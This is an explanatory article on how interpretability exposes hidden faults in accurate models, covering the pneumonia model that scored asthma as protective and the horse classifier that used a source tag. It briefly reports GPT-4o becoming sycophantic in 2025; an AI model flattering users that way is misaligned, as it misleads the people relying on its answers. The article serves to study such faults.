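# Finding the limits of accurate neural networks by interpreting them

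## Why a model can be accurate without being understood

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. They translate text, read medical scans and steer cars. Developers mostly judge them by accuracy, the share of examples on which a network gives the right answer. Accuracy doesn't measure how a network reaches its answers, and a network with an excellent score can still fail in ways that surprise its developers.

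Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network (or "model") computes its output. Researchers base these explanations, called interpretations, on the model's parameters, its internal activity or its responses to changed inputs. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the usual reason for wanting them: good performance on a test does not imply that the model has learned an adequate solution. It also expresses the usual hope that developers can fix a failure more easily once they understand it. Researchers disagree about how often interpretation reveals inadequate solutions or helps developers fix failures.

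### Training and scoring

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes a number to the next layer. The first layer takes in the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the last produces the answer. The weights, which are the network's parameters, start out random. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs match the right answers, as Castelvecchi (2016) explains in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*

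In symbols, take a network *f* with parameters θ, and *n* training examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*. Training searches for parameters that make this average small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here the loss ℓ measures how far an answer is from the correct one. The standard search procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change *L*, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this many times.

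The training formula contains no description of the task beyond the examples. The network can therefore learn any regularity in the data that lowers its average error, even one unrelated to what the developers had in mind. Reading the parameters afterwards doesn't settle which regularity it learned. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that scientists can know every parameter of a deep network and still be unable to match the activity of its units to properties they recognise in the data.

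To check that a network has done more than memorise its training examples, developers measure its accuracy on a test set, which is kept out of training. They usually create the two sets by randomly splitting one dataset, so both come from the same source. This guards well against memorisation but not against faults in the original dataset, because both sets contain them.

In an invented example, a network learns to read the first digit of handwritten postcodes from photographs of envelopes, all from one sorting office. One local firm prints a blue logo on its envelopes and sends nearly all its post to a district whose codes begin with 7. The network may learn to answer "7" whenever it detects the logo. The logo goes with 7 just as often in the test set as in training, so these answers count as correct. The logo is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but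 is not what the task is about. In another town, the logo would no longer help predict the digit. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a Humvee from camera images by recording how he drove. It seemed to work until the vehicle swerved at a bridge and he had to grab the wheel. According to Castelvecchi, Pomerleau extensively tested the network's responses to different images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road ran, so it steered wrongly at the bridge.

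Averaging causes a separate problem, which needs no shortcut. Suppose the envelope test set holds 10,000 photographs, of which 400 (4%) show addresses in pencil. Two networks each make 500 mistakes:

| | Errors on 9,600 ink addresses | Errors on 400 pencil addresses | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 200 | 300 | 95% |
| Network B | 480 | 20 | 95% |

Network B is 95% accurate on both kinds of address. Network A is about 97.9% accurate on ink and 25% accurate on pencil, and the weighted average still comes out at 95%:

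$$0.96\times 0.979+0.04\times 0.25\approx 0.95$$

At a sorting office near a school, where 40% of addresses are in pencil, Network A's accuracy would drop to about 69% and Network B's would not change. A developer choosing by test accuracy would have no reason to prefer either network.

Anyone who had recorded "pen or pencil" for each photograph could find the problem with pencil in a minute. Without that record, somebody has to look through the 500 mistakes and sort them into kinds to find their causes, which is called error analysis. This would probably work here, since three in five mistakes involve pencil, but it would not work for the blue logo, which produces hardly any mistakes.

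Other summary scores have the same weakness. The AUC (or AUROC), which is common in medicine, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is also an average over whatever cases the test set contains.

### Tools for looking further

A heatmap shows how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. A heatmap of an envelope, for example, might highlight the logo instead of the digit. The methods that produce heatmaps are called attribution or saliency methods, and they also work on text. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes an analysis of three question-answering models in which heatmaps showed that the models often ignored important parts of the question and relied on irrelevant words. But heatmaps can also mislead, and Räuker and colleagues use attribution methods as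 their example of explanations that give a false sense of security.

Other tools work on the model's activations, the numbers its units pass along while it processes an input. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict one given property, such as whether an address is written in pencil, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

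Sparse autoencoders need less guidance than probes, which require someone to decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for.

### What interpretation could add to testing

The general case for going beyond scores is that nobody can write down everything they want from a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for interpretability to this incompleteness. Checking every possible output for every possible input is infeasible, and some biases come to light only after the fact. (They also say plainly that not every system needs interpreting.)

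*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides its argument into three parts, according to how much the developers already know about what is wrong, and attaches a scientific standard to each.

In the easiest situation, the developers have seen the error and want to find its cause. Test results may show when a model fails and even what the failures have in common, but they don't show what to change inside it. A claim about the cause must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could disprove it. For example, the claim that certain units detect the logo and cause the false 7s can be tested by switching those units off. A heatmap that merely looks sensible doesn't meet this standard. The requirement goes back to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos and Leavitt, 2020), which argues that the field's over-reliance on intuition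 has in some cases produced illusory progress.

Lee and colleagues report success with concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts that experts have chosen and then derives its answer from them, so an expert can correct a wrong concept and get a better answer. Koh and colleagues (2020) did this for knee X-rays and improved the model's performance. However, experts must draw up the list of concepts, and it seldom transfers to another task. Sparse autoencoders have a worse record. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs and fails on similar ones, and different features can appear to control the same behaviour. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat-formatted text, but it failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

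A harder case is one where the output looks fine but the mechanism behind it may be faulty. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish grammar forces a choice of gender that the English leaves open, and the masculine is a valid choice. The model may have chosen it by grammatical default, or because it associates doctors with men. Suppose researchers find a single unit whose activity causes the masculine "el", and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit might detect doctors, which would mean the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would mean the unit is working correctly. Both explanations fit data like the training data perfectly.

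The standard here is reproducibility. Repeated analyses should produce the same interpretation, and it should hold on inputs unlike those that suggested it. Lee and colleagues concede that this isn't enough for their own example, since both readings of the unit can meet the standard. The two readings differ in their predictions about unfamiliar sentences, such as one about a woman doctor.

The most ambitious use of interpretation is to predict failures that nobody has seen. Suppose no one had ever thought of gender bias in translation. A researcher who examined the model's activations might notice that its features for profession and gender overlap, infer that it will make errors when a person's gender is atypical for their profession, and test this with sentences about women doctors. To meet this standard, an interpretation must let researchers predict what the model will do under given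 conditions. Lee and colleagues offer this example as a hypothetical. They list several ways to measure the overlap and note that each would predict different failures, but do not choose among them.

They also rate four families of method against the standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
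| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

("Attention" means reading an explanation from the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others in a language model.) No family meets all three. The ratings are a position paper's judgement and rest on no new experiment, but they are harder to dismiss because they come from people arguing *for* interpretability.

### The objection that the data are enough

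Pomerleau discovered the role of the grass by showing his network pictures and watching what it did, without deciphering a single weight. Perhaps this is normal, and anyone who has the data and can run the model will learn as much by examining its answers as by interpreting its weights.

In the best-known version of this argument, *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people mostly want it for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those goals, so insisting on interpretation mistakes one possible solution for the problem. Krishnan adds that a causal account of a network is often the wrong kind of answer. Pedeferri (2021), summarising the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, relays the comparison with a person who is asked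 the reason for an answer and describes their neurons firing.

Casper's *EIS II* (2023) presents the objection through a parable about a real error from 2015, when a Google image service labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher named Alice analyses the network's neurons at great length, and an edit based on her theory makes the model label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees hardly any Black people in it, and suggests adding some and retraining, which mostly works. Casper made up both outcomes, so the story illustrates the objection but isn't evidence for it. A reader commented under the post that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

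There is evidence that people can find a model's faults without examining its internals. Obermeyer and colleagues used large, detailed data sets to show that a proprietary algorithm, which health insurers applied to millions of Americans a year, was biased against Black patients. They did this without seeing inside the algorithm, though *Machine learning in medicine* maintains that a view of its reasoning would have made the work appreciably easier. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. According to Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part, though Potts, who works on interpretability, would have liked to report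 otherwise.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional auditor, argues that an audit should use all the available historical records to establish whether an algorithm treats some group badly, and that the algorithm's reasoning doesn't matter as long as it consistently passes the tests. The post acknowledges that this gives little information about where the fault lies or how to fix it, and leaves that to engineers.

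One reply is that such tests only work for groups someone has thought to check. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) observes that bias and fairness metrics always measure known attributes, so they miss biases that nobody anticipated. The pencil example has the same problem, because accuracy for a subgroup can't be measured without a column that identifies it. Beisbart and Räz instead call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick", because understanding, like money, may be a means to many ends at once. Krishnan also denies having made a decisive case for dropping the concept.

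Bob's method is also incomplete, because looking at the data shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones a model uses. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers discovered that in popular data sets a model could often guess the answer from one sentence alone. Lee and colleagues cite a later finding by Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on this shortcut. To find out whether a model does, someone has to study the model itself, though observing its responses to altered inputs may be enough.

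The objection is strongest where the failure already appears in data that somebody holds. Faults that people found by interpretation and would otherwise have missed would count against it, but interpretability tools have turned up few bugs that nobody knew about. Much of the testing relies instead on planted flaws, which researchers deliberately train into a model so that they can check a tool against a known answer.

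### Three kinds of limit

How much the objection matters also depends on the kind of limit. A model can be right for the wrong reason, like the network that reads the logo, or a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Error analysis is weak at finding these shortcuts because the model's answers are correct. Researchers have to change the input, change the source of the data, or find out what the answer depends on.

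A model can also be wrong on a kind of input, as Network A is on pencil. A failure mode is a describable kind of input that a model repeatedly gets wrong, and a blind spot is a failure mode that its developers don't know about. If the test set contains such inputs, developers can collect the model's mistakes and sort them, which is a simpler alternative to interpretation. A shortcut can become a failure mode when the data change. For example, once the firm with the blue logo starts writing to other districts, the network will reliably get those letters wrong.

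Finally, there are unlearnable cases, which are inputs or tasks that a given model and training procedure do not learn. A low score usually reveals these cases, but it doesn't show why the model failed. The network may be too small. The training signal may be unusable because no small change to the parameters lowers the loss enough for gradient descent to follow. Or the information may be missing from the data, as it would be if the camera had cut the first digit off every envelope. A larger network might help in the first case, a different training procedure in the second, and only new photographs in the third.

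## A pneumonia risk model that scored asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the group refused to use them on patients. A simpler model had learned from the same records to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

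### The study and the asthma rule

The project's goal was to cut the cost of care without harming anyone. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's aim as finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. The methods included neural networks, a program that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each patient characteristic a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability.

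Rich Caruana helped train the networks as a graduate student and later joined Microsoft Research. Two decades after the episode, he and his colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) that the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The rule learner was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers take this rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. The doctors thought it over and said that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia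 at once, some of them straight to intensive care, and asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. Prompt, aggressive treatment then brought their death rate below everyone else's. (The 2015 paper gives the intensive-care explanation as plain fact.)

The group knew they could repair the asthma problem in a network by retraining it without asthmatics, dropping the asthma column, or relabeling the asthmatics as deaths. They withheld the networks anyway because the networks might have learned similar patterns for other conditions. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnancy. If pregnant women also received extra care, a network might learn that pregnancy is protective and recommend sending them home. The group used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight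 and change it by hand.

### Why testing did not reveal the fault

The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. What a model learns from such records is

$$P(\text{death}\mid \text{patient},\ \text{usual care})$$

and what a doctor deciding on admission needs is

$$P(\text{death}\mid \text{patient},\ \text{sent home}).$$

The two differ most for patients who usually receive intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die under intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% matches the test records perfectly, while one that predicts 20%, the useful answer for deciding whom to admit, appears badly wrong. The dangerous model therefore scores better in testing, and more records from the same hospitals would only make that result more certain.

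This problem is harder to detect than the one with pencil addresses, which one extra column would have exposed. The pneumonia data already had an asthma column, but the model's accuracy for asthmatics would have looked fine, and error analysis would not have revealed the problem.

Caruana points out that the same prediction would suit an insurance company, which wants to know how many of its customers will die under the care they actually get. The asthma pattern becomes a fault only when a hospital uses the model to decide who gets that care, because those decisions change the care that produced the pattern.

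### Reading and editing an additive model

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset with a newer kind of model. A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The version they used also allows some terms that depend on two features at once, and goes by the name GA2M. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, with predicted probability *p*, it has the form

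$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds of death. On the right, β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

Training first fits the single-feature curves, then adds pairs of features that explain some of what the curves missed, keeping only as many as improve predictions on held-back data. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, making 56 terms in all. A doctor can look at every one, because each single feature is shown as a graph and each pair as a coloured grid. The age graph, for example, runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about +0.35 at 85 and over.

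As an illustration of what these scores mean, take a term worth −0.2 and a patient whose risk is otherwise the average for the data, 10.86%. The odds of death are 0.1086/0.8914, or about 0.122, and the log-odds are −2.105. Adding the term gives −2.305, and converting back gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{2.305}}\approx 0.091$$

so the predicted risk falls from 10.9% to 9.1%. If the term belonged to asthma, a doctor who disagreed could delete it, which would put the risk back to 10.9%, or redraw it as +0.2, which would raise the risk to 13.0%. Caruana and colleagues shift every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, which means that deleting one does not push predictions up or down overall.

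The dataset holds 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. On the same 4,352 test patients as in the 1990s, the models scored as follows:

| Model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (averages of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees trained in sequence) | 0.849 |
| GAM, no pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The differences are small. Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. Logistic regression used age bands and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up, and a GA2M restricted to the same ranges lost about 0.01.

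Like the older models, the GA2M learned to treat asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating further before removing the terms. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. The records gave 0 for every heart rate that was normal or unmeasured, which covered 91% of patients.

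In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana went much further, saying that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is a practitioner's impression, and it would be hard to check for models that nobody can interpret.

### The network itself

Nobody ever looked inside the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had certainly found it too. In his 2017 account, Caruana is "pretty sure" they had. The inference is reasonable, since the pattern was real and every readable model learned it, but Srikanth and Rudinger found that models do not always use a pattern in the data.

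The researchers could easily have checked this directly by switching the asthma entry in each patient's record from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk went down. They would only have needed to run the network, and they could have repeated the check for all 46 features.

*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) later developed a more systematic version. They train an additive "student" model to imitate a network's outputs, then read the student's curves. They tested this on new networks trained on the pneumonia data, with AUCs of about 0.82. In one experiment, they trained a network with blood oxygen and breathing rate given in coarse steps, but gave the student the exact values. The steps appeared in the student's curves, so the curves reflect what the network learned. Their examples from the pneumonia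 data don't include asthma.

Tan and colleagues did find unexpected behavior in a credit-scoring network. Its output was supposed to fall as the number of months since a customer last opened an account rose, but the student's curve went up. They then varied this input in the network itself, the kind of test that would have settled the asthma question, and the output rose with it for 70% of customers.

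Finding the original fault didn't require a model. A table of death rates for patients with and without each condition would have shown asthmatics doing well, though it could not have separated asthma from age or other differences between the groups. An additive model can separate them as far as the data allow. The pneumonia case is therefore good evidence for having doctors inspect what a model learns from the data, but much weaker evidence for interpreting neural networks.

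### Should high-stakes models be readable by design?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in areas such as medicine and criminal justice, and use readable ones from the start. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that approximates the first. If it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. An explanation may mislead even when the two models agree closely. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may behave much like one that uses race, because the three are correlated, but it would be false to say that the model based its prediction on race. The Pittsburgh inference was even weaker, because the rule learner was fitted to the patients' outcomes rather than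 to the network's predictions.

Rudin also argues that readable models are usually as accurate as unreadable ones when the data are tables of meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. But readable results exposed errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly.

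Rudin therefore suggests a possible ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform. But equal accuracy is hard to measure. A GA2M with its asthma term corrected would probably score slightly worse on the Pittsburgh test set than an uncorrected one, so a regulator comparing AUCs could prefer the dangerous model.

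Editing has problems of its own. Features in medical data are correlated, and deleting one can shift its effect to others. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that asthma contributes −0.2 and wheezing nothing, and that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, against 5% of the rest. If someone drops the asthma column and retrains, the wheezing term partly takes its place and settles at roughly

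$$-0.2\times(0.60-0.05)=-0.11$$

The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate here. Asthmatics who wheeze keep more than half of the false reduction in their predicted risk, and the model no longer has a graph labelled "asthma" that would reveal the error. In the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) therefore advises keeping suspect features in the data during training and correcting their terms afterwards. This leaves the other curves unchanged, but the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease may already include some of asthma's effect. Caruana also warns that an effect can move between a feature's own curve and its pairwise terms, so an editor has to check both.

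The data also do not show what the corrected term's value should be. They contain few asthmatics who went without prompt care, and sending some home to find out would be unethical. The expert has to guess, and no test on the hospital's existing records can show whether the guess was good. Caruana and colleagues explain how to make the edit but report no results for an edited model.

People may not be able to read these models in practice. In the same 2015 paper, a GA2M that predicts hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examine it through the top six terms for each of three patients. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces in typical GA2Ms are too irregular for a practitioner to check meaningfully against domain knowledge. Koike restricts the surface for each pair of features to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate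 as ordinary GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms.

### What readability costs in accuracy

On tabular data, recent comparisons mostly support Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested seven kinds of GAM on 20 datasets and found them competitive with black boxes such as boosted trees and neural networks. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call this strong evidence against the trade-off. Their own study covers 216 datasets but compares sixteen interpretable methods only with one another. Explainable Boosting Machines, a popular type of GA2M, were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best at classification, the kind of task in the pneumonia study. They also found that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train.

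Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test against black boxes in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. On 300 datasets, their GA2M ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. That is good for a readable model, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would still choose another method. They also removed a connected region from each of several datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed region. The GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, on 18 of 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.247 in R² (the share of variation that a model explains), but two datasets account for more than half of that.

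This result doesn't apply to asthma. Dimitriadis and colleagues deliberately studied shifts in which the range of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Sending asthmatics home changes that relation, so a smooth curve fitted to the old one will be wrong however well it extrapolates.

It is also unclear whether a GA2M would have closed the widest gap in the original study. The networks' lead of 0.86 to 0.77 came from the first dataset, and the 2015 paper reran only the second, where they had led by 0.02. A gap of 0.09 would matter for an illness that, according to Cooper and colleagues, caused over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. If no readable model could close it, withholding the networks would also have led to some patients being misjudged.

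GAMs are less suited to images and text than to tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, while GAMs remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Caruana acknowledges in his slides that GA2Ms do worse than deep networks on pixels and speech, and that they are intelligible only if their features are. Unlike a curve for age, a curve for the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader, because what a pixel shows depends on the pixels around it. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues make each curve a small neural network in *Neural Additive Models*, but the problem remains because the model still adds up separate contributions. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision but thinks that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks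 without losing accuracy. For image networks built without them, researchers have to study the finished network from the outside, often with heatmaps.

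## An image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs that recognise objects. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small copyright tag near the bottom edge because they come from the same online collection of horse photographs. Nobody seems to have noticed this for almost a decade, until a group in Berlin made heatmaps for a classifier that did well on horses. In some of the heatmaps, the tag was the most important part of the picture.

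People often retell this as a story about a deep neural network, but the classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared it with a deep network on the same photographs, and the deep network relied on the horse and its rider. (The network had a different shortcut, which involved aeroplanes.)

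A Fisher vector model measures small patches of a picture and summarises how they compare with 256 typical kinds of patch. It makes a separate summary for each of eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. A linear classifier then weights all these numbers. The group scored this model and a deep network by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The deep network was far better across all 20 categories, at 72.1% against 60.0%, but the two nearly tied on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

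### Dividing a score among the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method takes the score that a model gives to one answer, such as "horse", and divides it among the pixels of the picture. The pixels' shares, called relevance scores, have to add up to the model's output:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(\mathbf{x})$$

Here *f*(**x**) is the output for picture **x**, and *R*ₚ is the relevance of pixel *p*. Positive relevance counts towards "horse" and negative relevance against it.

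LRP starts by assigning the whole score to the output and then passes it back one layer at a time. If neuron *i* feeds neuron *j* in the next layer, its contribution *z*ᵢⱼ is usually its activity times the weight of the connection. Each neuron divides its own relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so an input that feeds several neurons collects a share from each:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

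Take a neuron with two inputs (the numbers are invented). Their activities are 2 and 1 and their weights are 3 and 2, so they contribute 6 and 2. If the neuron has a relevance of 4 to pass on, the inputs receive

$$\frac{6}{8}\times 4=3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{8}\times 4=1$$

which add up to 4 again. Each input then divides its share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels.

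Negative weights make this harder. If the second weight is −4, the contributions are 6 and −4, which sum to 2, and the rule gives the inputs 12 and −8. These still add up to 4, but both are much larger in magnitude than the relevance that came in, and they grow without limit as the contributions come closer to cancelling. Practitioners therefore use variants of the rule. One adds a small number to the denominator. Another, the αβ-rule, divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and β times the relevance among the negative ones, where α and β add up to 1.

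| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 12 | −8 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All three keep the sum intact, so the sum can't show which describes the neuron best. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 for the deep network's photographs and α = 1 for networks that play Atari games. For the Fisher vector model they had to spread relevance evenly over each patch, which made its heatmaps coarser. An LRP heatmap therefore depends partly on the choice of rule. It is safest to treat the heatmap as a hypothesis to test on altered pictures, especially since heatmaps have often missed faults that researchers planted.

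### Erasing the tag and pasting it on a car

When the group erased the source tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. The group then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the altered one as a horse.

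These are single edited pictures, but the group also split the test set's horse pictures into those with and without a tag. The Fisher vector model recognised a much larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

The Fisher vector model also relied on incidental cues in other categories. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. The deep network still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck.

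Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector model summarises each area of the image separately, which makes it easy to learn that something in a bottom corner matters. The deep network had also been trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. A deep network trained only on PASCAL VOC might have learned the tag too, so the comparison doesn't show that deep networks in general avoid relying on source tags.

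Anyone looking through the horse pictures could have spotted the tag without LRP, although apparently nobody did. Covering each part of a picture in turn and recording how the model's answer changes would probably have worked too, and requires only the ability to run the model. Comparing scores would not have been enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for the categories in which the two models' performance differed most, and this picked out birds, dogs and sheep, but not horses, boats or aeroplanes, where the Fisher vector model was doing well for bad reasons.

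They also found that both models recognised horses more easily in pictures with hurdles. The hurdles themselves were relevant to the Fisher vector model. The deep network's heatmaps instead highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees, so the group concluded that hurdles only happened to appear in pictures that were easy for the network. That conclusion rests on the heatmaps, and erasing the hurdles would have tested it directly.

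The same question about simpler methods applies to a network that played Atari pinball, which outscored human players by nudging the table and never used the flippers. The group noticed this when the heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. They accept that someone might have worked it out by watching the network play, but argue that this would have taken many more games.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

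Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, and a reviewer can easily miss a shortcut that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can check just a few examples from each group.

SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every picture in a category and shrinks each one, in this study to a grid of 20 by 20 numbers. (Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.) It then builds a graph in which every heatmap is a point. A line joins two heatmaps if either is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. The matrix *W* records the lines, with a 1 for each joined pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, *D*, has the number of lines at each point on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting one from the other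 gives the graph Laplacian:

$$L=D-W$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix show how many groups there are. Suppose there are only four heatmaps, with a line between the first two and another between the last two. Then

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. There is one zero for each completely separate group, so here there are two groups.

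Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but the large jump after it, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups. A standard clustering program then uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of *L* to compare categories with different numbers of pictures. Finally, a person judges whether each group reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

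For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The group identified four strategies:

- a horse with its rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- a source tag in a wide picture

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so one shortcut can form several groups. The tag appears twice, presumably because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same grid puts it in different places. The deep network's horse heatmaps formed a single group, as did the photographs themselves.

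### The deep network's shortcut for aeroplanes

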